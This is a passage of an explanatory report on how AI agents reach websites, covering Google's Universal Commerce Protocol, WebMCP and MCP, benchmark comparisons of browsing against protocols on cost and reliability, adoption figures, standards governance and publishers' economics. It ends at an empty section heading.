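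Suppose Priya asks her agent for a printer cartridge that costs less than £30, and the agent finds a shop that sells one. The agent first fetches the shop's profile, a file that every UCP shop publishes at the same place on its website, `/.well-known/ucp`. The sample in Google's *UCP profile* lists the protocol version, the address for requests and the capabilities that the shop supports, such as checkout. It also includes public keys, which the agent can use to verify that later messages come from the shop. According to Salesforce's *Configuration and Discovery*, a shop on Salesforce's software gets its profile from settings that the owner saves in an administration screen, and agents can read the profile without logging in.

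The agent's side also declares its capabilities, and the two sides use the ones they share. Shopify's *Universal Commerce Protocol* lists discounts, loyalty schemes and subscriptions among the capabilities a shop can offer, and the two sides agree on a payment method in the same way. If the shop has a loyalty scheme that the agent doesn't support, Priya can still buy the cartridge but won't collect the points.

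The agent then opens a checkout with the cartridge's product number and a quantity of one. The shop replies with the price and total. Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), the official specification, expresses amounts in the currency's smallest unit, so £24.99 becomes 2499. The agent adds Priya's address, chooses a delivery option and tries a discount code, and the shop recalculates the total after each change. Google's *Under the Hood*, a guide for programmers with a sample shop, follows much the same order, from discovery to checkout to discount. Once Priya approves the total, the agent submits the payment details. In some cases it also submits a signed record that she authorized the purchase, which a companion protocol, AP2, provides. The shop takes the payment and returns an order number. The shop remains the seller, so Priya contacts it rather than Google if the cartridge doesn't fit.

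When a purchase needs a step that the messages don't cover, the shop can return a link to its own checkout page, where Priya finishes the purchase. A furniture shop might do this so that she can choose a delivery slot from a calendar. Most of the purchase then goes through a protocol, and the last part happens on an ordinary web page.

An agent can use UCP and MCP together in a single purchase. UCP's website, Universal Commerce Protocol, lists support for MCP and A2A alongside REST, the usual style of web API. According to Finqu's *UCP API reference*, each shop on the e-commerce service has a REST address and can also turn on an MCP address. storekit's *UCP Discovery* describes a profile for food-ordering sites that lists each venue and its MCP address. An agent that uses one of those addresses sends MCP tool calls, and the tools follow UCP's rules for carts.

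Once an agent knows which shop to visit, the shop's profile describes what it supports, but the profile doesn't help the agent choose among the thousands of shops that sell printer cartridges. Salesforce's guide leaves product discovery to each platform and gives separate instructions for Google. Google can therefore still influence which shops an agent considers, even when the purchase follows an open protocol. The Universal Commerce Protocol also doesn't cover everything people buy yet. Its full documentation lists lodging and food as the next industries, but their detailed specifications are still to come.

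OpenAI and the payments company Stripe had already published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, alongside a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT. A purchase follows similar steps. The agent opens a checkout, the shop keeps the total up to date, and the agent completes the order with a payment credential that the shop can charge. Here too the shop remains the seller. As first published, the protocol mainly covered checkout and the product lists that shops supply to an AI company. UCP added the public profile and capability matching, so an agent could approach a shop without a prior arrangement. The two protocols compete for much of the same business, but their messages are not interchangeable, so a shop that wants to sell through both must support both or leave the work to the company that hosts it.

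Universal Cart, by contrast, is a Google product. In May, Oreskovic and Goldman (2026) reported in *Google’s I/O conference showed how the company is being completely rebuilt* that Google planned a shopping cart that would work across merchants and services, along with new protocols for secure purchases by agents. A shopper might put a cartridge from one shop and a lamp from another in the same cart. UCP would be an obvious way to turn that cart into two orders, since both shops would receive messages in the same form. The shopper would see Google's cart and perhaps never visit either shop's website.

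### WebMCP

An MCP server or a UCP address lets an agent skip a website's pages, while WebMCP puts the tools inside the pages. The draft specification, *WebMCP*, comes from the Web Machine Learning Community Group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), where companies develop web standards. The draft's editors work for Microsoft and Google. *WebMCP* compares a page that uses the protocol to an MCP server whose tools run in the page's own script rather than on the company's computers.

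The restaurant's developers could offer the same `find_tables` tool by adding a few lines to the booking page:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "find_tables",
  description: "List free tables for a date, time and party size",
  inputSchema: bookingSchema,
  execute: async (input) => searchTables(input)
});
```

The name, description and input schema serve the same purposes as in MCP. The `execute` line connects the tool to a function that the page may already have, perhaps the one that runs when a person clicks "Find a table". For a simple form, the developers may not need to write a script. They can add a `toolname` and a `tooldescription` to the form's code, and Chrome turns the form's fields into the tool's inputs (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026, *Declarative API*).

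When the agent opens the page, the browser can give it a list of tools. According to *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), each entry contains the tool's name, description and schema, the address of the website that registered it, and some optional hints. One hint marks a tool that only reads information. Another marks a tool with serious consequences, such as booking a flight or transferring money, so that the browser can ask the user first. In a demonstration from Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, an agent tries to book an appointment through the same small form with and without WebMCP. The agent has three tools when it uses WebMCP, but otherwise has to make sense of more than 40 elements in the DOM. Google built the demonstration to promote the standard, so it shows the intended use rather than a typical website.

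The function runs in the open page, using the user's login. If Priya is signed in to her account with the restaurant, `book_table` can use her saved phone number and add the booking to that account. With a separate MCP server, she would normally have to authorize the connection first, and the restaurant would have to build a way for her to do that. MCP's maintainers report that developers spend more of their integration time on authorization than on anything else, so WebMCP saves them a lot of work. Priya can also watch the page change as the agent uses the tools, and take over if she sees a mistake.

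These advantages depend on a page being open in a browser. Chrome for Developers (2026) warns that an agent has to visit a website to learn whether it has any tools, and that Google designed WebMCP mainly for browsers with a person present. A website with a complicated interface may also need a lot of new code. Restaurants could have to change their own pages too, because many of them display a booking form from another company's website in a frame, and Chrome doesn't let such a frame register tools unless the surrounding page permits it. Until each restaurant made that change, adding WebMCP to the booking form could have no effect on its page.

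WebMCP is still an experimental draft, neither a W3C standard nor on the formal track to become one. Chrome supports it in an origin trial, which lets registered websites use an unfinished feature with ordinary visitors for a limited time. On 5 November, the unofficial guide *WebMCP* listed a similar trial in Microsoft Edge, support in ChatGPT's desktop app and an experimental version in Brave. Mozilla and Apple had not yet settled their positions for Firefox and Safari. In August, Southern (2026) reported in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting WebMCP into live products.

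Early adopters have had to revise their code. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) lists several functions that the group removed or replaced during the spring. The group also moved the whole interface from `navigator.modelContext`, which a website following the April draft would have used, to `document.modelContext`, which Chrome's current instructions use. A restaurant with one booking form can update its code in a few minutes, but a large shop might prefer to wait.

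### Whether the two routes are separate

An agent that uses WebMCP seems to combine the two methods in Pichai's prediction. It opens a page built for people, as any browsing agent does, and then sends structured requests to functions that the website's owner defined for software.

| | Browsing | WebMCP | MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent open a page? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who defines the actions? | The agent's developer | The website | The website |
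| Where do they take effect? | In the page | In the page | On the website's server |
| Whose login applies? | The one in the browser | The one in the browser | One that the user authorizes separately |

For each action, the agent either clicks a button or calls a tool, but it can do both during one visit. Priya's agent could use a tool to find a free table and then type her request for a high chair into an ordinary text box, because the restaurant's developers never made a tool for it. A UCP purchase can likewise start with protocol messages and finish on the shop's checkout page.

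Websites also vary in how much they prepare for software. The least prepared pages have unlabelled buttons, and an agent can use them only by looking at the page. Clear labels for screen readers make a page easier to operate, and structured data makes its facts easier to extract, though the agent still has to click. Adding a `toolname` to a form lets the agent use that form without clicking. A full set of tools covers most of what the site does, and a separate server removes the need for the page. An owner can stop at any of these stages and do more for the booking form than for the rest of the site.

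The last step matters most to anyone who earns money from the page. A newspaper that adds WebMCP tools still receives a visit, with its design and advertisements on the screen, even if the agent ignores them. If the newspaper offers its articles through an MCP server, the reader may never open the site. WebMCP is therefore closer to browsing in its effect on the newspaper's business, though it is closer to MCP in how likely the agent is to fill in a form correctly.

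Google is one of WebMCP's main sponsors, but WebMCP doesn't fit neatly on either side of Pichai's distinction between browsing web pages and using protocols. If it counts as a protocol, protocol use can grow considerably without agents leaving web pages, and a site owner can start by adding two labels to a form instead of setting up a new server. An agent could then browse and use a protocol in the same visit, so counting agents' actions would measure their use of each route better than counting their visits.

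## Whether protocols scale better

Priya's restaurant booking took 19 rounds of the loop in a browser, but the model ran three times when it used MCP. A task with fewer rounds should cost less and give the model fewer chances to make a mistake, which is the simplest argument for Pichai's claim that protocols scale better. But "scale" could have four meanings in Southern's summary, and whether protocols scale better depends on which one Pichai intended.

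| Meaning of "scale" | Which route does better now |
|---|---|
| Cost and time per task | Usually protocols, unless the agent has to read a long list of tools |
| Reliability over long tasks | Protocols, where the tools cover the task, though the gap is narrowing |
| Work of connecting many agents to many websites | Browsing, though a shared protocol needs far less work than private APIs |
| Number of websites an agent can use today | Browsing, by a wide margin |

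### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. The agent completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ, because every step has to go right. At 98 per cent per step, it gets through twenty clicks about 67 per cent of the time and three tool calls about 94 per cent of the time.

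| Success at each step | Twenty clicks | Three calls |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 35.8% | 85.7% |
| 98% | 66.8% | 94.1% |
| 99.5% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

The route with fewer steps is much better for a mediocre model but hardly better for a very good one, unless the task is long. An agent that gets 99.9 per cent of its clicks right still fails about one in ten tasks that take a hundred clicks.

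Real agents can do better than the formula because they notice some of their mistakes. If Priya's agent opens January instead of December, the next screenshot shows the wrong month and the agent can go back. Repairing half its mistakes would raise an agent's success rate from 98 to 99 per cent for each click, and from 67 to 82 per cent over twenty clicks. But some mistakes, such as confirming a table for the wrong evening, take effect at once.

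The comparison also assumes that a call is as reliable as a click, although a call does more. The `find_tables` tool has three inputs, and the model could get any of them wrong. If each call worked only 87 per cent of the time, three calls would succeed no more often than the twenty clicks. Mistakes also aren't really independent. An agent that can't operate one restaurant's calendar will probably fail there every time, and may never fail at the restaurant next door. The formula explains why long tasks are hard, but only experiments can show how much a protocol helps.

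### Connecting many agents to many websites

Suppose 50 companies each make an agent, and 10,000 websites each have their own API. To connect every agent to every website, programmers would need to write 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 custom integrations, and each new website would require another 50. If they all used one shared protocol, each company and each website would implement it once, for a total of 50 + 10,000 = 10,050 implementations, and each new website would add one.

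The real total depends on how many protocols there are and who implements them. If every website and every agent had to support both UCP and the competing Agentic Commerce Protocol, the total would double to 20,100. If the 10,000 websites were spread across 20 e-commerce services, and each service added one protocol for all its customers, the total would fall to 70.

This is a good argument for protocols over private APIs, but not over browsing, because browsing requires no new work from the websites. The 50 companies still have to build agents that can browse. If Pichai meant the work of connecting agents to websites, his claim is true only when protocols are compared with private APIs.

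### Comparisons on the same tasks

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, tested three agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o on WebArena, the benchmark of copied websites. One browsed by reading each page's accessibility tree, another wrote short programs that called the websites' APIs, and a third could do either at each step. The browsing agent completed 14.8 per cent of the tasks, the API agent 29.2 per cent and the combined agent 38.9 per cent.

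One task was to count the changes a particular user had made to a software project. The browsing agent logged in, found the project's history and scrolled through other people's changes until it ran out of steps. It then answered that the user had made none. The API agent requested the full list and counted the user's entries with three lines of code.

The combined agent did best on all five websites and on tasks that spanned two of them. On the shop management site, it completed 41.2 per cent of the tasks, about twice as many as either of the other agents. One of those tasks was to delete the negative reviews of a pair of running shorts. The API had no way to delete reviews, and the browsing agent needed too many steps. The combined agent found the product through the API and then deleted the reviews on its page.

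The API agent saved fewer steps than the arithmetic above suggests. Tasks that the APIs could handle needed 2.1 calls on average, but the agent took 7.8 steps per task, against 8.4 for the browsing agent. It spent most of its steps reading documentation, fixing its own errors and checking results. It also cost far more, at about $1.20 per task against $0.10, because its instructions included long lists of possible requests. It still cost more per completed task, at roughly $4 against about 70 cents for the browsing agent.

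GPT-4o was also poor at browsing by today's standards, so an API would probably improve a current agent's success rate by less than it did in the experiment. The agents used each site's own API because Anthropic had not yet published MCP.

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) tested protocols directly in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*. They built four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest white Xbox with enough storage or buying a given graphics card. One agent browsed the shops through the accessibility tree, another used MCP, and a third used NLWeb. The fourth searched an index the researchers had built in advance from the shops' pages, and bought products through ready-made functions without opening the websites. The researchers ran each agent with GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

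The table gives the averages. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when an agent misses correct products or includes wrong ones. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies charge by the token.

| Route | F1 | Tasks fully correct | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 0.67 | 57% | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
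| MCP | 0.75 | 62% | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 64% | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 seconds |
| Index of pages | 0.77 | 68% | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 seconds |

Agents using the protocols were somewhat more accurate and much faster. The browsing agent took 23 steps per task on average, including filling in search boxes and checkout forms. The extra four minutes may not matter much to someone buying one graphics card. A company running a million such tasks would pay about $520,000 for browsing, $270,000 for MCP or $100,000 for NLWeb.

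Each shop's MCP server had its own function names and result format, while all four NLWeb servers returned results in the Schema.org vocabulary. The agents were about equally accurate with both, but they used almost twice as many tokens with MCP. Agents can apparently handle four different formats, though a common one may reduce the number of tokens they use.

The lead in accuracy varied by task and model. On vague requests, such as a compact keyboard for working on a laptop away from home, the browsing agent scored 0.63 and the MCP agent 0.59, perhaps because looking around the shop helps with such requests. On the 15 tasks that involved filling a cart or checking out, GPT-4.1 completed all of them by browsing and 73 per cent through MCP. GPT-5 completed 67 per cent by browsing and 93 per cent through MCP.

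Some of the protocols' lead in accuracy probably came from the search tools used in the test. The MCP and NLWeb servers had a newer kind of search that matches products by meaning, while the browsing agent had to use the shops' ordinary search boxes. The most accurate and cheapest route was searching an index of the shops' pages, which involved neither browsing nor a protocol. Like browsing, an index requires no new work from a shop, but the shop has to let a crawler copy its pages, and prices can change after the copy.

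Other estimates of the cost of browsing vary widely. Reflex's *Computer use is 45x more expensive than structured APIs* reports a 45-fold difference on a single task. Reflex sells software that generates APIs, so it has an interest in a large figure, and it tested only one browsing client. Steiner and colleagues found that browsing cost about twice as much as MCP and five times as much as NLWeb. In the experiment with GPT-4o, however, the API agent cost twelve times as much as the browsing agent.

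An agent's design can make as much difference as whether it browses or uses a protocol. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) compared three browsing agents, all using the same model, on 45 tasks in Canvas, a website that universities use to run courses. OdoBot completed 76.4 per cent of the tasks with about 900,000 tokens, while WebVoyager, an older agent, used 4.6 million and completed fewer. A company with an inefficient browsing agent could therefore save many tokens by improving it, without waiting for any website to adopt a protocol.

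### Long tool lists and poor tools

The model has to read about every available tool before it can choose one. In the GPT-4o experiment, the copy of the code-hosting service GitLab had 988 possible requests. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) repeated that experiment with five newer models. The agents still used more tokens with the APIs than without them, and took more steps, because they had to search the long lists for the right request.

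Developers can avoid much of this overhead. For sites with more than a hundred requests, Song and colleagues first gave the model a one-line summary of each and let it look up the details of the ones it selected. A shorter list is better still. Lou and colleagues also tested WALT, a system with an average of eight tools per website, and its agents needed fewer steps with the tools than without them. Priya's restaurant needs only three tools. An agent connected to 10,000 such restaurants would have 30,000 tools, but it could load just the three for the restaurant Priya chose. WebMCP already loads tools this way.

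A short list of tools doesn't help an agent if the tools are bad. Song and colleagues' API agent completed 43.9 per cent of tasks on the GitLab copy, which had good documentation. It did poorly on a copy of the discussion site Reddit, which had only 18 requests and no documentation. After the researchers had GPT-4o write the documentation, the agent completed only 9.4 per cent of the Reddit tasks. When they added 13 more requests, including one for voting on posts, its success rate doubled to 18.9 per cent.

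Good tools still help newer models. Lou and colleagues tested five models on WebArena, and all of them improved by 12 to 20 percentage points with the APIs. GPT-5's score rose from 36.5 to 49.9 per cent, and GPT-5 mini's from 19.3 to 38.9 per cent.

Tools written by a language model were less useful. WALT's tools, written by GPT-5 mini, helped weaker models but lowered GPT-5's score from 52.9 to 50.9 per cent. In another system, SkillWeaver, many tools performed sequences so long and specific that no agent ever used them. The researchers concluded that a tool should carry out a short, predictable operation, such as a search, and leave the decisions to the agent.

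These results don't mean that website owners should avoid using AI to write their tools. WALT and SkillWeaver explored websites from the outside and turned sequences of clicks into tools. A shop's own developers can connect a tool directly to the function that adds an item to the cart. Such a tool is likely to be more reliable, even if a model writes its code.

WALT's browsing agent also did well without any tools. It scored 52.9 per cent with GPT-5, while the same model scored 49.9 per cent on largely the same tasks in the other client with hundreds of API requests. Adding an API helped that weak client a lot, but did not make it better than a good browsing agent.

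### Tasks that no tool covers

Browsing's clearest advantage is reach. An agent can try almost any public website by opening it, but few websites offer tools. In May, Google (2026) named nine companies that were experimenting with WebMCP, including Booking.com, Etsy and Target. Counting websites understates the protocols' importance a little, because one large travel site may handle more bookings than thousands of small hotels.

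A website may offer tools but lack the one an agent needs. Song and colleagues examined 100 of the API agent's tasks and found that 50 were impossible through the APIs alone. Of the other 50, the agent completed 33, misunderstood six and made errors in its API calls on 11. Gaps in the APIs therefore caused about three times as many failures as the agent's mistakes.

*GUI vs. CLI* reports a similar problem. It compares agents that operated a screen with agents that used ready-made skills from a command line. The best screen agent completed 59.1 per cent of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2 per cent. The command-line result rose to 69.3 per cent when the researchers filled gaps in the skills, but they used the test's own checks to guide the additions, so the expanded skills suited the tasks unusually well.

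An agent can also waste money when it lacks the tool it needs. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared agents that used tools, a browser or a command line on the same business software. The tool-using agents were cheapest in most of the 18 task categories. But when they searched the help articles in ServiceNow, a system for managing office requests, they used 391,000 tokens per task because they kept calling tools that could not return the answer.

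An agent can browse when it has no suitable tool, as Song and colleagues' combined agent did. That agent used both browsing and API calls in 77.7 per cent of its tasks, but it did not always choose well. When asked for the email address of a project's most active contributor, it tried only to browse and ran out of steps, though the API agent found the address with a single call.

Other agents also neglect their tools. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) studied agents that could operate desktop programs through the screen or through MCP. About a quarter of the tasks had no usable tool. Among the rest, the better of two models called a tool in fewer than one task in four. In VLC, a media player, tools could help with nearly every task, but neither model ever called one. If agents behave the same way on the web, most could still click through a website's pages even after its owner adds good tools.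 Developers can probably train agents out of this habit faster than website owners can add missing tools.

*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) proposes a way to give agents fast access to many websites that have never adopted a protocol. Most modern pages already exchange data with private APIs in the background, so agents could discover those requests and share them with one another. But the owner of a private API can change it without warning, and may never have agreed to let agents use it.

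### Better and cheaper browsing

*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026), the newest comparison, found almost no difference in success between using a screen and using a text API. It tested the same Gemini Flash model in four programs built for tasks such as moving through a 3D building and marking objects in a video. Both versions of each program offered the same operations. The scores were within four points of each other, and the screen version did better in two programs.

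None of these programs was a website, and the researchers designed the screens for agents, so the model didn't have to deal with cookie notices or advertisements. The result is still important because the API offered the same operations as the screen. In many earlier comparisons, the API agent could get a complete answer with one request, while the browsing agent had to assemble it from several pages. Aggarwal and Welleck expect capable agents to succeed equally often by either route, though they say efficiency may differ.

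If they are right about websites too, protocols will gradually lose their advantage in reliability, at least on short tasks. This fits the arithmetic, since an agent that gets 99.9 per cent of its steps right is nearly as reliable over twenty clicks as over three calls.

The cost advantage may last longer, because the interface partly determines how many steps an agent needs. Reflex goes further, arguing that better models will make each step cheaper but won't reduce the number of steps. However, Aggarwal and Welleck's agent could send up to 16 clicks and keystrokes at once before it looked at the screen again, so a better model can complete the same form in fewer rounds. Sending many actions at once is risky, since a pop-up after the second click could spoil the rest.

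Developers can also reduce the cost of each round. A model processes the whole conversation again, including old screenshots, each time it runs. If an agent keeps every screenshot, it processes one in the first round, two in the second and so on, for a total of 210 over twenty rounds. If it keeps only the latest four, the total is 74. *Screenshots or Tools?* found that screenshots made up most of the cost of an agent that used both routes. Discarding the screenshot that followed a successful tool call hardly reduced accuracy, because the tool's reply already contained the result in text.

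If AI became cheaper across the board, the ratio between the cost of browsing and the cost of using a protocol would stay the same, but the saving per task would shrink. At the prices Steiner and colleagues paid, an agent saved 25 cents per task by using MCP instead of browsing. If a shop's connection cost $5,000 to build, agents would have to complete 20,000 tasks to save that much. If models became ten times cheaper, they would have to complete 200,000. The shop would pay for the connection, but the company that runs the agent would keep the saving.

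## Why protocols may take longer

Pichai also said that protocols will take longer to develop. Priya's agent can browse a restaurant's website once somebody has built the agent. Before it can use a protocol there, somebody has to write the specification, companies have to build support into their agents or browsers, and the restaurant has to adopt the protocol.

| Protocol | Specification | Support in agents and browsers | Use by websites |
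|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Published in November 2024 | ChatGPT and Cursor within a year | Rare among the most visited sites in April 2026 |
| WebMCP | A draft that is still changing | Chrome preview in February 2026, ChatGPT in August | Close to none in July 2026 |
| UCP | Published in January 2026 | Google's AI Mode and Gemini | Shopify and several large retailers at launch |

### Writing a protocol and building it into agents

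The early work on MCP and UCP went quickly because one company or a few partners could decide the text themselves. ChatGPT and the programming tool Cursor supported MCP within a year of its publication, according to *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026). Google's partners for UCP included Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. According to the search-marketing site I Love SEO (2026), UCP puts a buy button inside AI Mode and Gemini, so Google had a use for it from the start.

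WebMCP has taken longer because it has to work in browsers from rival companies. In February, Brosset (2026) called the six months since his previous article on WebMCP "an eternity in the world of AI" but hardly any time in web standards. Chrome's team released an early preview that month, announced a public trial in May and opened sign-ups to developers in June. On 26 August, nekuda (2026), a company that sells software for managing WebMCP tools, reported in *ChatGPT Now Supports WebMCP* that OpenAI had added support to the browser in its desktop app. WebMCP had reached a competitor's product six and a half months after Google's preview, even though the draft kept changing. Chrome's developers have tentatively scheduled a general release for version 157, directly after the trial ends.

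### How many websites have adopted them

Websites are much further behind. In April 2026, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, scanned the 200,000 most visited domains, leaving out those that agents have no reason to visit, such as advertising servers. Jesus and Morrison report in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* that fewer than 15 sites had either an MCP Server Card or an API Catalog. A Server Card is a file that tells agents where to find a site's MCP server and what it offers, and an API Catalog is a similar list of APIs. The Server Card is only a draft proposal, and a site can run an MCP server without one, so the scan probably missed some servers. But an agent visiting one of those sites for the first time might also miss the server.

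The community directory webmcp.cool (2026) listed 75 WebMCP sites on 5 June. A July survey by Spronta, cited by the website auditor Lumar, found almost no use outside demonstrations. Lumar also says Expedia, Booking.com and Shopify have announced support. These figures predate ChatGPT's support for WebMCP, so the number of sites has probably risen since.

Cloudflare's scanner also checks for UCP, but Jesus and Morrison gave no figure for it. A count of UCP merchants would be hard to interpret because a company that hosts online shops can turn the protocol on for all of them at once. The total could include many shops whose owners didn't choose it and have never sold anything to an agent.

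Counts of MCP servers are far higher, but they are counts of software projects. By June 2026, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) had collected 78,302 candidates for *MCP-Eco* from directories, software registries and code searches, and they warn that some may not be MCP servers. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) started with 73,338 and kept 19,388 after removing duplicates, projects that no GitHub user had starred, and those without clearly described tools. A server in either collection may have no connection to a public website and may only let an agent edit files on its owner's computer.

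### Why websites and agents wait for each other

A website owner has little reason to build tools that no agent uses. In May 2026, the web agency StudioMeyer (2026) found that none of the mainstream agents called WebMCP tools on websites; they all worked from the DOM or screenshots. ChatGPT's support for WebMCP gives owners more reason to build these tools, but only for customers who use its desktop browser.

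Agent developers have the same problem in reverse, as Cloudflare found with Markdown, a simple text format. Websites can send agents their pages in Markdown instead of the usual code, which in some cases cut the number of tokens by up to 80 per cent. But only 3.9 per cent of the scanned sites did so, and only three of seven agents tested in February asked for Markdown by default. Websites and agent developers therefore both have a reason to put off the work until more of the other group supports the format.

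OpenAI, however, added support for WebMCP when hardly any websites had tools for it, and launched a competition to encourage developers to build some, backed by Google Chrome, Cloudflare, Shopify and others. A large AI company can go first because adding a protocol to one product takes few of its resources. Website owners are now the main cause of the delay.

Rival standards give those owners another reason to hesitate. In *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack*, de Santana and Cortiz (2026) argue that the number of protocols and tools makes it hard for organizations even to start. They describe six protocols, including an Agent Communication Protocol, which shares its initials with the Agentic Commerce Protocol. They tested combinations of three models, three protocols and four programming frameworks on 300 web tasks, and concluded that the best combination may depend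 on the task.

The choice is easier than it sounds for most owners, because many of these protocols do different jobs. A restaurant that wants to take bookings can ignore the ones that connect agents to each other. But a shop has to choose between UCP and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, unless its hosting company supports both.

Browsing also makes adding a protocol less urgent. In a 2026 talk, *Computer-use models will agentify the web, not APIs*, Yutori co-founder Dhruv Batra argued that flight search already has APIs but restaurant menus and schools' purchasing records mostly don't. Batra (2026) expects agents to reach the many small websites by looking at their pages. His company sells browsing agents, so he has an interest in that outcome, but his argument fits the restaurant's case. If an agent can already book a table through the website, the owner gains little from adding a protocol,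 and even less as browsing improves.

However, browsing by agents could eventually encourage owners to adopt protocols. A restaurant that saw hundreds of agents try to use its booking form would have evidence of demand that it lacks today. Nabors advises owners whose customers use AI assistants to try WebMCP on one important task and watch its use for three to six months.

### Who controls the standards

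An owner who adopts a protocol also depends on the people who can change it. The W3C Community Group drafting WebMCP can't make it a formal web standard on its own. The group planned in May to seek early comments from W3C's accessibility, privacy and security groups and its Technical Architecture Group, which checks that new features fit the rest of the web (W3C, 2026). The architecture group had not delivered its review by 20 August, according to later W3C minutes, and its public entry for WebMCP was still labelled "Missing: Multi-stakeholder support". Without support from Firefox and Safari, a restaurant's tools would work in only some of its customers' browsers.

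Site owners who adopt WebMCP now may have to rewrite their code, but if they wait for approval, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI may already have settled how it works. Another W3C group, the AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, warned in its technical notes that people should comment before companies' early implementations made the design effectively permanent.

The Agentic AI Foundation now oversees MCP, the protocol that Anthropic created. The foundation began in December 2025 and is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Because this oversight is more neutral, OpenAI or a bank can build on MCP with less fear that Anthropic will change the rules to suit its own products. By October 2026 the foundation had 305 members, including the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). More than 2,500 people have contributed to MCP, according to *Two Years of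 MCP Builders*, by the protocol's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026).

A protocol can still change under neutral ownership. In *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, published by the Agentic AI Foundation, Rafael Granados describes the July version as a break with the earlier standard, particularly for services that run on many computers. Companies that built such services early now have to redo some of their work.

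Both shopping protocols came from companies that wanted to sell through their own products. A shop can use either one, but how many customers it gains depends largely on what Google and OpenAI do with their assistants. Both companies change their plans often. Google closed Project Mariner after 17 months, and OpenAI retired its Atlas browser soon after launch and moved the technology into ChatGPT. A protocol with many independent backers is safer for a shop because it can continue if one company changes its plans.

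### One success and one retreat

Schema.org shows that website owners will do extra work for machines when they get something for it. The big search engines backed this single vocabulary, so owners did not have to choose between rivals. Search engines were already visiting their pages, and a recipe site that labelled its cooking times and ratings could get a larger, more attractive listing in Google's results. Software for running websites soon added much of the markup automatically. By 2015, Guha and two colleagues found Schema.org markup on nearly a third of the pages in a sample of 10 billion.

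WebMCP has some of the same advantages, since large companies back it and an owner can add it to an existing page. But Nabors points out that it doesn't help new customers find the site. A recipe site had an immediate reason to add Schema.org markup, whereas a restaurant that adds WebMCP has to hope that agents already on its page will complete more bookings. If Google or OpenAI began sending more customers to sites with tools, adoption could speed up considerably.

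Twitter and Reddit, by contrast, began charging for much of their API access in 2023. For years both had let outside developers use their APIs for free, and many people read the sites through independent apps. In February, Twitter announced the end of most free access, and it soon introduced paid plans that started at $100 a month and cost large users tens of thousands. In July, Reddit began charging many commercial apps $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Apollo, a popular Reddit app, was making about 7 billion requests a month, which would have cost roughly $20 million a year, and its developer shut it down.

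The two companies had reasons to retreat. Independent apps could show posts without the advertising that paid for the sites, and AI companies were collecting the same posts to train models. A newspaper that opened an MCP server could face both problems, and a shared protocol wouldn't prevent it from later charging for access or turning the server off. Developers who build an agent around such a server therefore take the same risk as Apollo's developer did.

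### Who gains from an agent's visit

A restaurant earns money when Priya eats there, whether she or her agent booked the table. A shop gets paid when an agent buys a printer cartridge. Both have good reason to adopt a protocol if it brings them business they would otherwise lose.

Some shops also earn money from the visit itself. Amazon sells advertising next to its products and suggests other things to buy, and an agent that goes straight to the checkout would ignore both. Nabors contrasts Amazon with Shopify, whose customers are the merchants. Shopify does well when its merchants sell more, and it has embraced shopping by agents.

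A publisher that relies on advertising has less to gain. Parag Agrawal, a former chief executive of Twitter, now runs Parallel Web Systems, which sells web search for agents. In Sequoia Capital's *Parallel's Parag Agrawal*, he says subscriptions have a similar problem. A publisher might know that 20 out of every thousand human visitors subscribe, but it doesn't know how many visits by agents will lead to a sale, if any.

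Publishers' experience with AI answers in search may also discourage them. I Love SEO cites a Pew Research study of 68,879 searches by about 900 American adults, published in July 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 15 per cent of searches without an AI Overview and 8 per cent of searches with one. They clicked a link inside the overview 1 per cent of the time. Google may show overviews more often for questions with a short answer, so the overviews may not account for the whole difference.

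Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, estimated in April 2025 that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 34.5 per cent. Its estimate had risen to 58 per cent by February 2026, according to PPC Land. Condé Nast, the magazine publisher, had overestimated its traffic three years in a row. In May its chief executive, Roger Lynch, said he had told staff to plan as though search would send them no visitors.

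Google disputes the broader picture. Its head of Search, Reid (2025), wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks from Search to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. She said slightly more visitors were staying on the page they clicked instead of quickly returning to Google, and that reports of dramatic losses often relied on flawed methods. Her article included no underlying figures, so outsiders can't check the claim. Pichai did not dispute the trend Lynch described when *Decoder*'s host asked him about Condé Nast in May 2026. He said publishers understood their businesses better than he did.

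Google and the publishers could both be right. Reid also wrote that people were moving towards forums, videos and podcasts, so a magazine could lose many readers while the total stayed level. This evidence is about people who read an answer on Google's page instead of clicking a link, so it doesn't measure the effect of agents. But publishers let Google read their pages in return for visitors, and those who think the exchange has gone badly will probably want better terms before they build tools for agents.

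### Paying websites for access

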